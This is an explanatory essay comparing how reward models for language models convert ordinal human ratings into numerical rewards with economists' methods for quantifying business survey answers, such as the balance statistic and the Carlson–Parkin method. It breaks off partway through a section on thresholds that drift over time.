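# Turning ordinal human ratings into reward signals: what reward models assume, compared with the methods economists use to quantify survey answers

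## What does a rating contain, and what does a reward need?

Companies that train language models pay people to judge the models' answers. The judgements are either words, such as "slightly better" or "mostly helpful", or points on a short scale, such as four out of five. Training requires a numerical score for each answer and adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. These scores come from a reward model, a second machine-learning model that learns from the human judgements and can then score answers no person has read.

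Economists met a similar problem decades earlier. In 1948 a research institute in Munich, now the ifo Institute, began asking manufacturers what they expected to happen to their output and prices (Pesaran and Weale, *Survey Expectations*, 2005). Firms in such surveys answer that output will go up, stay the same or go down, but forecasters want a growth rate. This work produced three main methods for converting the answers into a rate. The balance statistic, which Oskar Anderson used in 1952, subtracts the share of firms answering "down" from the share answering "up". The Carlson–Parkin method of 1975 assumes a distribution of expectations across firms and infers its average from the shares. The regression method, from 1984, uses past official figures to estimate how much weight to give each share. Economists have one large advantage over AI developers, because a statistical office eventually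 publishes the growth rate and anyone can compare the converted answers with it.

Some training doesn't depend on human judges, because a program can check the answers to many mathematics problems. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that for tasks such as writing an engaging story, no program can verify the creativity, pace or plot.

### How people give their judgements

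A single-response rating scores one response on its own. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset for which about 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On helpfulness, 4 meant "extremely helpful", 3 "mostly helpful", 2 "partially helpful", 1 "borderline unhelpful" and 0 "not useful or helpful at all". In one of the worked examples in the raters' instructions, the prompt was a paragraph about a pop song, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it contained any religious comments. The reply "No" earned a 4 for helpfulness, and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" earned a 3. A developer can tell from these scores that the longer reply was judged worse, but not by how much.

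At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and threw out the cases where even those were more than two points apart. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all the ratings. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which the team found made the scores better calibrated, so even these individual ratings involve some comparison. The earlier *HelpSteer* (2023) used only one rater per response, and it rated responses individually rather than in pairs partly to save labour. Ten responses need ten ratings, but comparing every pair takes 45 judgements.

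In a graded comparison, the rater sees two responses and decides which is better and by how much. For Meta's Llama 2 model, Touvron and colleagues (2023) required raters to pick one response and then choose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The more than 6,400 raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, from 77 countries and regions, had three grades in each direction: "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They could also reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call the two equal. Wang and colleagues coded the grades from −3 to +3, averaged the three closest answers for each pair and rounded to a whole number. If two raters find the first response slightly better and a third finds the second slightly better, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to 0. The team left pairs that scored 0 out when training its reward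 models.

The business survey question is shorter. The European Commission's *The Joint Harmonised EU Programme of Business and Consumer Surveys* (2023) sets out the wording for institutes across the European Union, which together survey about 134,000 firms and 32,000 consumers a month. The institutes ask manufacturers, "How do you expect your production to develop over the next 3 months?" Manufacturers can answer that it will increase, remain unchanged or decrease. Analysts then work with the share of firms giving each answer, U for "increase", S for "remain unchanged" and D for "decrease", which sum to one.

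Sauer explains in *Methodology of the ifo Business Survey* that the institute prefers set categories to percentages mainly because they take less effort to answer. Pesaran and Weale suggest that asking for exact figures may also discourage people from replying, and that the figures collected may be more precise without being more accurate. The European consumer survey does include a numerical question about inflation. Respondents first choose a category for how prices have moved over the past year and then, unless they chose "stayed about the same", estimate the change in per cent. "Stayed about the same" is the fourth of five answers, after three degrees of rising and before "fallen", so the middle category is not the neutral one.

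### Order without distance

All of these answers are ordinal, meaning that their categories have an order but no stated distances between them. On a cardinal scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences, so the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 31. Nobody has established that the step from "borderline unhelpful" to "partially helpful" is as large as the step from "mostly helpful" to "extremely helpful", although the digits printed beside these labels make the steps look equal.

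The distances between ratings matter once anyone averages them. Suppose three raters score two responses from 1 to 5. Response A gets a 4 from all three, while Response B gets a 5 from two and a 1 from the third. If the ratings are equally spaced, A has the higher average, 4 compared with 3.67, but B would have the higher average if the distance from 4 to 5 were more than half the distance from 1 to 4.

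| | Ratings | Average, categories coded 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average, categories coded 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Response B | 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 4.33 |

A scores higher under the usual coding, but B scores higher when the top category counts as 6, although the ratings are the same and both codings keep the categories in order. This can happen because B has more ratings in the top category while A has more ratings of 4 or above. If one response had at least as many ratings as the other at or above every category, it could not score lower under any coding that increases from each category to the next.

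Psychologists have argued for decades over whether to treat ordinal ratings as numbers. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three leading journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the standard name for graded answer scales. Every article they found that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as ordinary numbers. They also showed that doing so can produce false effects, miss real ones, and reverse the order of two groups.

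Some researchers defend treating ratings as equally spaced. *A new approach to expert reviewer detection and product rating derivation*, a study of online reviews, reports an argument by the methodologist Spencer Harpe that people who see numbers seem to place them on a "mental number line", so the intervals may really be equal. This argument has some force for bare numbers or stars. It is weaker for a scale like HelpSteer2's, where each number has its own written description, and weaker still for graded comparisons, where raters choose between phrases.

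Assumptions about the distances between ratings can enter before any reward model exists. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 ratings "ordinal scores", and give that as their reason for measuring agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. This statistic assumes distances between the ratings, because it counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

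### Why training needs the distances

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models "proxy objectives" because they stand in for the human approval that developers want but cannot collect for every response. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, which raises the average score over many prompts and responses.

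The table above also applies to a model's overall style of answering. Suppose a model can learn either a cautious style, which earns a 4 on every prompt, or a bold one, which earns a 5 on two prompts out of three and a 1 on the third. The raters did not say how much the top category should count, but training favours the cautious style if it counts as 5 and the bold style if it counts as 6.

The size of a reward also matters because developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, to keep it from learning strange behaviour that scores highly. A change to the model then raises the total only if it adds more reward than penalty. A gap of 0.1 between two responses can therefore lead to a different model than a gap of 1, even though the same response scores higher in both cases. In one training run, Wang and colleagues rescaled the rewards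 using their mean and standard deviation in the team's own dataset, then tried five penalty weights before choosing one. The weight they chose is meaningful only for rewards on that scale.

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores. In another run, the same team generated ten responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring as a good example and the lowest-scoring as a bad one. They would have kept the same two under any increasing transformation of the score. But the score was a weighted sum, with weights of 0.65 on helpfulness, 0.8 on correctness and 0.45 on coherence, so it depended on the distances between values within each attribute.

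For graded comparisons, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that the difference between two rewards should have the correct sign and magnitude. The sign shows which response the rater preferred, and the magnitude shows how strongly.

### Latent values and thresholds

Economists and builders of reward models have largely settled on the same account of how people choose an answer. They assume that the respondent or rater has a latent value in mind, a number that is not observed. Thresholds divide the range of possible values into one interval per category, and the person reports the category whose interval contains the value. There is one fewer threshold than there are categories, so a five-category scale has four.

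In Pesaran and Weale's version for the business survey, the latent value is the growth a firm expects. The firm answers "increase" if expected growth is at or above an upper threshold, "decrease" if it is at or below a lower one, and "remain unchanged" if it is in between. The range between the thresholds is the indifference band, which runs from −λ to +λ in the symmetric case. If λ is 1%, a firm that expects growth of 0.6% and a firm that expects a fall of 0.6% both answer "remain unchanged".

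For a graded comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues take the latent value to be the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Call this difference *s*. Raters do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model adds a random error ε, and the rater gives answer *k* when

τₖ₋₁ < s + ε ≤ τₖ

where the τ's are the thresholds in ascending order. If the error follows a logistic distribution the model is an ordered logit, and if it follows a normal distribution, an ordered probit.

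The two versions treat disagreement differently. In the economists' version, the distribution describes real differences in what the surveyed firms expect. A reward model usually has one score for each response, so the error term includes everything that makes raters differ, whether carelessness or a real difference in taste.

Neither version can recover the latent values from the answers alone. Since U, S and D sum to one, a survey with three categories yields only two independent numbers. As Pesaran and Weale observe, Carlson and Parkin used both to find the mean and spread of a normal distribution. That leaves nothing to determine λ. If every firm's expected growth and λ both doubled, every firm would give the same answer as before. Adding a constant to all the latent values and thresholds would not change any answers either. Something outside the answers has to fix the zero and the unit,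 as the freezing and boiling points of water once did for the Celsius scale.

### Four assumptions

Anyone who converts ordinal answers into numbers therefore has to assume four things.

1. The shape of the distribution. The same shares imply a different average if the latent values, or the errors around them, follow a skewed curve rather than a normal one.
2. The position of the thresholds. An analyst can place them by hand, space them evenly or estimate them from data. For three-way answers this comes down to the width of the indifference band and whether it is symmetric.
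3. How far raters share the thresholds. The standard Carlson–Parkin method gives every firm the same band in every period. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters hired through one contractor mostly chose "better", while those hired through another stayed closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though the second group may also have had easier prompts.
4. The source of the unit. Economists can take theirs from published statistics, in per cent. No office publishes the true helpfulness of a response, so the unit of a reward has to come from somewhere else, such as the category numbers or the assumed size of the raters' errors.

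People often make these assumptions without stating them. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers of reward models have "(unconsciously)" adopted the usual assumption about how raters produce their labels. Even a plain average of scores from 1 to 5 involves an assumption on each of the four points: that the latent values within each category average out to the number on the label, that the categories are evenly spaced, that every rater divides the scale in the same places, and that the unit is one step on the form.

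## What does subtracting the downs from the ups assume?

The balance statistic is the simplest of the three survey methods. If half of firms answer "up", a quarter "same" and a quarter "down", the balance is 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points. It ranges from −100, when every firm answers "down", to +100, when every firm answers "up". Anderson used the balance in 1952. Pesaran and Weale note that Henri Theil, a Dutch economist, justified it that same year by treating the shares of answers as probabilities.

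Seventy years later, the balance is still in everyday use. The European Commission reports its survey results mainly as balances, though it also publishes the share of respondents who gave each answer so that analysts can try other methods. Its confidence indicator for industry is the average of the balances for expected production, order books and stocks of finished goods, with the sign of the stocks balance reversed.

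### The same number on other scales

Some well-known indices are the balance in another form. Purchasing managers' indices (PMIs), which come from monthly surveys of companies, add the share of firms reporting an increase to half the share reporting no change. Economists call such figures diffusion indices, because they show how widely a change has spread. Since the three shares sum to one,

U + S/2 = ½ + (U − D)/2

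and publishers usually multiply the result by 100, so a balance of zero becomes a PMI of 50. In an example from the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, 63 of 132 answers are "up" and 44 are "same", which gives an index of 0.64. The other 25 answers make the balance 38/132, or 0.29, and adding half of that to 0.5 gives 0.64 again.

The ifo Institute used a third scale for its World Economic Survey, which in 2005 covered about 1,100 experts in 90 countries. One question was whether inflation would be higher, about the same or lower in six months. As Henzel and Wollmershäuser (2005), in *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method*, explain, the institute gave these answers grades of 9, 5 and 1 and published the average for each country. That average is

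9U + 5S + 1D = 5 + 4(U − D)

so it contains the same information as the balance. According to *New Developments on the Ifo World Economic Survey* (2017), the institute then switched to plain balances to match international practice and make the results more intuitive.

### When every rise is the same size

The balance, U − D, is exactly proportional to the average expectation if every firm that answers "up" expects growth of *c*%, every firm that answers "down" expects a fall of *c*%, and every firm that answers "same" expects no change. The average is then *c*(U − D). For the balance to track the average over time, *c* also has to stay constant. If half of firms expect to grow by 2%, a quarter expect to shrink by 2%, and the rest expect no change, the average is 0.5% and the balance is 25 percentage points. If the growing firms now expect 4%, the average rises to 1.5%, but the balance is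 still 25 points.

How much this matters depends on whether the economy changes mainly through the number of firms growing or through the amount they grow. Pinto (2025), in *Understanding Diffusion Indexes*, used data on about 260 sectors to separate these two parts of US employment growth. Until 2020, changes in how many sectors were adding or losing jobs accounted for a substantial part of the fluctuations. The size of the changes mattered more in recessions, and it dominated in the pandemic. Pinto expects diffusion indices to do poorly for wages, because a company that gives its whole workforce a large rise still counts as one "up".

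Economists at the European Central Bank have a rule of thumb that depends on a constant *c*. They subtract 50 from the PMI and divide by ten to get quarterly growth in per cent (de Bondt and Saiz, 2024, *Is the PMI a reliable indicator for nowcasting euro area real GDP?*). A PMI of 52 means growth of 0.2%, and *c* in the formula above is 5. The rule worked well before the pandemic. The bank's PMI-based forecasting models then underpredicted growth by 0.4 percentage points in 2021 and 0.3 points in 2022, before the average error fell to almost zero in 2023. The models missed some of the effects of reopening and supply disruptions, but a count of growing firms would also have missed unusually large rises.

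Subtracting the downs from the ups also assumes that rises and falls are equally large. Cunningham tested this for the Bank of England in *Quantifying survey data* (1997), using a survey of British manufacturers. The test gave the shares reporting a rise and a fall separate weights in an equation for official output growth. If rises and falls were equally large, the weights would be equal with opposite signs. The estimates were +0.01 for rises and −0.07 for falls, and Cunningham rejected symmetry for most of the survey questions tested. The exact ratio may be imprecise, because the two shares tend to move together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

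Cunningham argues that firms answer "same" when they cannot be sure that output has changed, and that in a growing economy a fall therefore has to be larger than a rise before a firm reports it. Estimates of output growth based on the balance were too low by an average of 0.4 percentage points a quarter, but adding a constant to the equation corrects this. The remaining error varied little, with a variance equal to 3% of the variance of estimated output growth, although the problem was larger for exports.

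### When expectations are evenly spread

Firms that answer "up" do not all expect the same growth, so a more realistic derivation starts from a distribution of latent values. Suppose they are spread evenly between μ − *h* and μ + *h*, where μ is the average and *h* is half the width of the range. Suppose too that the indifference band, from −λ to +λ, lies inside this range. The share answering "up" is the length of the range above λ divided by its total length, and the other shares follow in the same way:

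U = (μ + *h* − λ) / 2*h*

D = (*h* − μ − λ) / 2*h*

S = 2λ / 2*h* = λ/*h*

Subtracting D from U cancels both *h* and λ in the numerator and leaves

U − D = μ/*h*

The average is therefore *h* times the balance. Since *h* = λ/S, it is also

μ = λ(U − D)/S

*Using the results of qualitative surveys in quantitative analysis* (D'Elia, 2005) uses an even distribution in this way to show that the balance is a special case of the probability method, the family of methods that includes Carlson–Parkin.

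Rises and falls no longer have to be equally large. If latent values run from −3% to 5% and λ is 1%, firms answering "up" expect 3% on average and those answering "down" expect −2%, but the balance is still proportional to the average across all firms. The spread of expectations, *h*, has to stay constant. In the next table, λ stays at 1% while the average and the spread change over three months.

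| | Range of expectations | Average | U | S | D | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −3% to 5% | 1% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25 |
| February | −1.5% to 3.5% | 1% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| March | −3% to 7% | 2% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40 |

Between January and February, the balance rises from 25 to 40 only because firms agree more; average expected growth does not change. Between February and March, average expected growth doubles, but the balance stays at 40. The share answering "same" changes both times, and dividing the balance by that share gives the right average every month.

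Dividing by S makes the estimate unstable when S is small. If the balance is 10 and the share answering "same" drops from 4% to 2%, the estimated average doubles from 2.5% to 5%, even though very few firms have changed their answer. D'Elia warns that the probability method can produce very volatile series for this reason. The risk is smaller in surveys like Cunningham's, where an average of 48% of manufacturers reported unchanged output.

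The balance is less jumpy, but it moves too little when nearly all firms agree. Under the even distribution, once expectations have risen so far that nobody answers "down", a further rise in the average moves the balance only half as much as before. Once everyone answers "up", the balance stays at 100 however much growth firms expect.

### Half up, half down

If half of firms answer "up" and half answer "down", the balance is zero, as it is when every firm answers "same". In both cases, the PMI is 50 and the old World Economic Survey grade is 5. Pinto calls the first situation high polarisation and the second uniform stagnation, and warns against taking a zero balance to mean that nothing is changing.

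The two zeros also differ in how narrowly they limit the average. If every firm answers "same" and λ is 1%, the average must lie between −1% and 1%. If firms split evenly between "up" and "down", the average could be almost anything. For example, if the growing half expects 10% and the shrinking half expects −2%, the average is 4%. The formula that divides by S can't give the average in this case, because it gives zero divided by zero.

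The variance of the answers can separate the two cases. *The Information Content and Statistical Properties of Diffusion Indexes* (2020), by Pinto, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Robert Sharp, examines it alongside the balance. With "up" coded as 1, "same" as 0 and "down" as −1, the variance is U + D − (U − D)², which is 1 for the even split and 0 when everyone answers "same". In the Richmond Fed's survey of manufacturing employment, Pinto found that the index and this measure of disagreement moved in opposite directions until 2010, then rose together until 2018, so one cannot be used in place of the other.

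Averaging graded comparisons of AI responses hides disagreement in the same way. If raters split evenly over a pair, the average is 0, the same as if they all thought the responses equal. Every 0 in HelpSteer3-Preference came from disagreement, because its raters could not rate two responses as equal.

### From three answers to five

For questions with five graded answers, such as whether a household's finances have got "a lot better" or "a little better", the European Commission uses a weighted balance. It counts the extreme answers in full and the moderate ones at half:

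B = (PP + ½P) − (½M + MM)

Here PP and P are the shares choosing the very positive and positive answers, and M and MM are the shares choosing the negative and very negative ones. The five answers therefore have the codes 1, ½, 0, −½ and −1, which are equally spaced. Someone whose finances got a lot better counts twice as much as someone whose finances got a little better.

An average rating is the balance on another scale. If B is the balance as a fraction, the average of ratings from 1 to 5 equals 3 + 2B, and the average on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4 equals 2 + 2B.

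With equal spacing, the weighted balance is the average of a broad balance, which subtracts all negative answers from all positive ones, and an extreme balance, which counts only the top and bottom categories. The next table applies this split to Responses A and B from the earlier example.

| | Broad balance | Extreme balance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (4, 4, 4) | 100 | 0 | 50 |
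| Response B (5, 5, 1) | 33 | 33 | 33 |

A wins because equal spacing gives the broad balance and the extreme balance the same weight. If the extreme balance had more than two thirds of the weight, B would win. An analyst who picks equal spacing has decided how much strong opinions should count, usually without evidence.

The codes also fix which answer counts as zero. In the European question about past prices, the formula gives "stayed about the same" a code of −½ because it is the fourth answer. If every consumer chose that answer, the balance would be −50, even though nobody had reported a fall in prices.

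### Why economists still use the balance

The balance is easy to explain, and anyone can check it by hand. It uses no official figures or estimated parameters, so revisions to official statistics cannot change it. Some organisations have published only balances, as the British Chambers of Commerce did for its quarterly survey when Cunningham wrote. Outsiders therefore could not apply a method that needs the separate shares.

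The balance also tends to move much like the measures produced by more elaborate methods. D'Elia points out that the shares of answers in a survey are usually highly correlated over time. When more firms answer "up", fewer answer "down", so almost any sensible combination of the shares will rise and fall at about the same times. Driver and Urga (2004), in *Transforming Qualitative Survey Data*, judged the balance satisfactory for investment, output and exports, three of the six variables they studied in British manufacturing. Comparing the methods by their forecasting errors is a harder test, and the results are mixed.

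This defence is strongest for someone who wants to know when the economy is turning. D'Elia adds that the choice of distribution can strongly affect the level and variability of the converted series, even when it hardly moves the turning points. Henzel and Wollmershäuser find balances of limited use in statistical models of the economy because they give a direction rather than an inflation rate.

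D'Elia's argument applies less well to ratings of AI responses. A business survey collects hundreds or thousands of answers to the same question every month, and the shares move together because the economy moves most firms in the same direction. HelpSteer2 kept only three ratings per response. A reward model also has to compare responses that may have divided the raters in quite different ways, so the choice of codes can change how the responses rank.

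## How does the Carlson–Parkin method turn three shares into a mean?

The formula λ(U − D)/S gives the right average only if expectations are spread evenly, which is unlikely. An even spread would mean that as many firms expect the highest growth rate in the range as expect the average one, and that no firm expects more than the highest. In 1975, Carlson and Parkin instead assumed a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which most values lie near the average, to estimate how much people expected prices to rise.

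### From shares to a mean and a spread

As before, μ is the average expectation. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far expectations typically lie from that average. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share to a number of standard deviations.

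Since firms answer "up" above λ and "down" below −λ, a share 1 − U of firms lies below λ and a share D lies below −λ. Therefore

1 − U = Φ((λ − μ)/σ)

D = Φ((−λ − μ)/σ)

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both lines gives the position of each threshold, in standard deviations from the mean:

z_U = Φ⁻¹(1 − U) = (λ − μ)/σ

z_D = Φ⁻¹(D) = (−λ − μ)/σ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes μ and leaves z_U − z_D = 2λ/σ. Adding the two lines removes λ and leaves z_U + z_D = −2μ/σ. Solving these for the two unknowns gives

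σ = 2λ/(z_U − z_D)

μ = λ(z_D + z_U)/(z_D − z_U)

In Henzel and Wollmershäuser's example for the inflation question in ifo's World Economic Survey, 40% of experts answer "higher", 50% "about the same" and 10% "lower", and λ is 0.2 percentage points. Then z_U = Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.25 and z_D = Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The two thresholds are 0.4 points apart, or 1.53 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.4/1.53 = 0.26 points. The upper threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean expected rise in inflation is 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.13 points. Assuming a uniform distribution instead of a normal one would have given 0.12 points.

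σ measures how much respondents disagree with one another. Pesaran and Weale warn against treating it as a measure of how uncertain each respondent is. If every expert expects inflation to rise by half a point, σ is zero even if none of them is confident.

### Setting λ from official figures

The shares determine μ and σ only as multiples of λ. In the example, μ is 0.67λ and σ is 1.30λ. The standard method keeps λ constant, so changing the value of λ rescales every estimate by the same factor and leaves their pattern over time unchanged.

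Carlson and Parkin chose the λ that makes the average estimate equal to the average official figure over the same period. This is the unbiasedness assumption. If xₜ is the official figure for period *t* and rₜ is the ratio (z_D + z_U)/(z_D − z_U) from that period's answers, then

λ = Σxₜ / Σrₜ

where Σ means the sum over all periods. If the ratio averages 0.5 and output actually grew by 1% a quarter on average, λ is 2%.

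Zuckarelli (2015), in *A new method for quantification of qualitative expectations*, objects that respondents do not know the future when they answer. In principle, their errors only need to cancel out, but even sensible forecasters can err in the same direction for years, for example while inflation is steadily falling.

The assumption also means the results can't be used to test whether expectations are biased. Suppose firms expected growth of 2% on average, the economy grew by 1%, and the true λ was 4%. The method would set λ at 2% and report an average expectation of 1%. The narrower indifference band would hide the firms' optimism, and the average forecast error would be zero whatever they had believed.

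Henzel and Wollmershäuser checked this by asking the experts how far inflation would have to move before they changed their answer. Based on those thresholds, US respondents had overestimated inflation by an average of 0.43 percentage points between 1991 and 2004. With λ set by the Carlson–Parkin method, the average error for the same respondents was only 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

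The method can reverse the meaning of the answers. In the early 1990s, more US experts expected inflation to rise than to fall, but it fell. Only a negative λ, −0.23, could make the average expectation match the outcome. A negative λ puts the threshold for "higher" below the threshold for "lower", so the converted series moved in the opposite direction to the answers. λ was also negative for France and the United Kingdom.

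Breitung (2008), in *Assessing the Rationality of Survey Expectations*, shows that the traditional method becomes very imprecise when the average of the official figures is close to zero. This is probably because λ is one average divided by another, and both are small if respondents are roughly right about the direction. A slight change in either can then greatly change the size of λ or flip its sign. This is a particular problem for the ifo question, which asks about changes in the inflation rate, because rises and falls in inflation tend to cancel out over a decade. It is less likely to arise with the price changes that Carlson and Parkin studied, because prices usually rise.

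Another drawback is that each new official figure changes the estimate of λ and so revises the whole series. In 1982 Batchelor suggested choosing λ to minimise the squared forecast errors, which allows the average error to differ from zero. His method also relies on outcomes that respondents could not have known.

### Counting the unknowns

A survey with three categories gives two independent shares but has four unknowns: two thresholds, a mean and a spread. Carlson and Parkin removed one unknown by placing the thresholds symmetrically around zero, at −λ and λ, and another by taking λ from official figures. Adding categories would still leave two more unknowns than independent shares, because each new category adds one share and one threshold.

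Once λ is fixed, the two shares determine μ and σ exactly. If every category has some answers, some normal curve will always fit the shares perfectly, so the fit is not evidence that expectations are normally distributed.

If respondents can answer only "up" or "down", there is one independent share and one threshold. Pesaran and Weale note that an analyst can then find the mean or the spread but not both, and usually assumes a value for the spread. If the threshold is zero and 70% answer "up", the mean is 0.52 standard deviations above zero. That is 0.52% if the standard deviation is 1% and 1.05% if it is 2%, and the answers are equally consistent with both. The same problem arises for reward models trained on plain choices between two responses.

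With five categories, each survey yields four independent shares. If the thresholds stay the same over time, each survey adds only two unknowns, the mean and the spread, so a normal curve will rarely match all four shares. Pesaran and Weale conclude that analysts cannot assume constant thresholds in this case and can at most keep each period's thresholds as close as possible to their average.

Economists who convert answers to the European consumer survey into numbers let the thresholds change every month but impose a pattern on them. The survey asks whether, compared with now, prices will rise faster, rise at the same rate, rise more slowly, stay about the same or fall. "Rise at the same rate" covers a band around the inflation rate that consumers think they are experiencing, *p*, and "stay about the same" covers a band around zero. If each band is symmetric, the four independent shares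 are enough to find the only unknowns, which are the half-widths of the two bands, the mean and the spread.

Let S₁ to S₅ be the shares of the five answers, in that order. The positions of the four thresholds, from highest to lowest, are

z₁ = Φ⁻¹(1 − S₁)

z₂ = Φ⁻¹(1 − S₁ − S₂)

z₃ = Φ⁻¹(1 − S₁ − S₂ − S₃)

z₄ = Φ⁻¹(S₅)

and expected inflation is

μ = −p(z₃ + z₄)/(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

If consumers think inflation is 2%, and the shares are 20%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the formula gives expected inflation of 1.64%. The band for "the same rate" runs from 1.33% to 2.67%, and the one for "about the same" prices from −0.37% to 0.37%.

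In this version the unit comes from *p*, which analysts can set to the latest official inflation rate or estimate from the survey's question about past prices. They do not have to assume that expectations are right on average, so they can test that assumption. The method fails when consumers think inflation is zero, because the two bands then coincide and the formula gives zero whatever people expect.

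### Empty categories and small samples

A normal curve never reaches zero, so it always implies some respondents above the upper threshold and some below the lower one. If nobody answers "up", z_U is infinite and the formula for the mean cannot be evaluated. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore add 1/(2n + 1) to the empty category, where *n* is the number of respondents, and subtract the same amount from the opposite category. If five of ten experts answer "same" and five answer "down", the share for "up" becomes 4.8% and the share for "down" becomes 45.2%. These shares equal 0.48 and 4.52 people, which still round to zero and five. The estimated mean is −0.87λ.

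The correction works much less well when everyone agrees. In July 1996, all 16 Italian experts expected inflation to fall. Henzel and Wollmershäuser took 1/33 from "lower" and divided it equally between the two empty categories. With 1.5% of answers now between the thresholds, the formula gives a mean of about −14λ. At their estimate of λ for Italy, 0.65, that is an expected fall in inflation of nine percentage points, although the experts had agreed only on the direction. When the two economists left out this survey, their estimate of λ went from 0.65 to −8.19.

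Müller (2010), in *You CAN Carlson-Parkin*, proposes a different fix. Among firms that expected "no change", the median change that later occurred was zero. Building this regularity into the procedure solves the problem of empty categories and improves the variance estimates.

Categories are often empty by chance in small surveys. If 10% of all experts expect a fall, a sample of 20 will contain none of them about one time in eight. A sample of six, the average for Greece in the ifo survey, will contain none more than half the time. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore left out countries with very few respondents. They also combined the answers from all euro area countries, weighted as in the official price index, and the combined shares needed no correction.

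Sampling error is a problem even when no category is empty. Löffler (1999), in *Refining the Carlson–Parkin method*, measured it with Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw artificial respondents from a known distribution and apply the method to their answers, so that the estimates can be compared with the true mean. Pesaran and Weale conclude from these simulations that the error can be considerable in small samples, even when expectations follow a normal curve.

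### When opinion has two peaks

If nobody answers "same", z_U and z_D are equal and the formula divides by zero. Henzel and Wollmershäuser's correction moves a small share from "up" and "down" to "same". But having only a few "same" answers can be almost as bad as having none. In October 2000, 13 French experts expected higher inflation, seven expected lower inflation, and only one expected no change. No category was empty, so no correction applied, yet the estimate was so extreme that leaving it out changed λ for France from −0.61 to 1.94.

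The French experts seem to have split into two camps, but a normal curve has only one peak. The curve must be very wide to put many people on both sides of the indifference band and almost nobody inside it. The formulas give a standard deviation of 15.7λ and a mean of 5.7λ. If one of the 13 had answered "about the same" instead, the mean would have been 2.4λ.

Suppose λ was 0.2 percentage points, the 13 all expected a rise of 0.5 points, and the seven all expected a fall of 0.5. The true mean would be 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.47. The Carlson–Parkin method would give a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 3.13.

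### Other shapes

Henzel and Wollmershäuser justify the normal curve with the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. But respondents read the same news and official forecasts, so their expectations are not independent. Other economists have tried different curves.

The derivation works for any distribution that has a mean and a standard deviation and keeps its form when it shifts or widens. The analyst only replaces Φ⁻¹ with the inverse cumulative distribution function of the new distribution. For a logistic distribution, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal, this is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and even fatter tails. The next table gives the estimated mean under four distributions, as a multiple of λ.

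| Up / same / down | Even | Normal | Logistic | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 50% / 10% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 80% / 18% / 2% | 4.33 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 1.80 |

The choice of distribution makes little difference in the first row, where half of respondents are in the middle. In the second row, the even distribution gives a mean more than twice that of the Laplace. Estimating a separate λ for each distribution would not remove the difference, because moving from the first row to the second multiplies the mean by seven under the even distribution and by only 2.4 under the Laplace.

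Vermeulen (2012), *Quantifying the qualitative responses of the output purchasing managers index*, compared the uniform, logistic and Laplace distributions using surveys of manufacturers in the United States and the euro area. All three gave very similar estimates of monthly output growth. The choice of distribution noticeably affected forecasts only during the financial crisis, when the Laplace did best. It may have mattered then because answers become lopsided in a crisis. The Laplace also has support from earlier research, which found that firms' actual growth rates follow it.

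Berk tried t-distributions, which have adjustable tails and, in one version, can be skewed. A skewed distribution would suit a period when most people expect moderate inflation and a few expect very high inflation. But the amount of skew is a third unknown, which two shares cannot determine, so the analyst has to choose it or get it from other data.

A piecewise uniform distribution allows two peaks. It is flat within each category but can have a different height in each, so the middle can be nearly empty. The analyst has to set outer limits, since a flat distribution cannot go on for ever. If these are −M and M, firms answering "up" expect (λ + M)/2 on average, and firms answering "down" expect the same amount with a minus sign. The mean is therefore

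μ = (U − D)(λ + M)/2

which is the balance multiplied by a constant. With λ at 0.2 and M at 0.8, the French answers give a mean of 0.14. This formula works even when categories are empty, but if M stays fixed it misses changes in how much firms expect to grow, as the balance does.

Researchers who have compared the method's results with respondents' own figures disagree about how much its false assumptions matter. Maag (2009), in *On the accuracy of the probability method for quantifying beliefs about inflation*, found that in Sweden the converted averages followed the reported ones closely even though the assumptions did not hold. Breitung and Schmeling (2013), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, found a surprisingly weak correlation between the two for stock market forecasts.

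### Thresholds that drift over time

Some economists drop the assumption of a constant, symmetric band. If the lower threshold is *a* and the upper threshold is *b*, the formula for the mean becomes

μ = (b·z_D − a·z_U)/(z_D − z_U)

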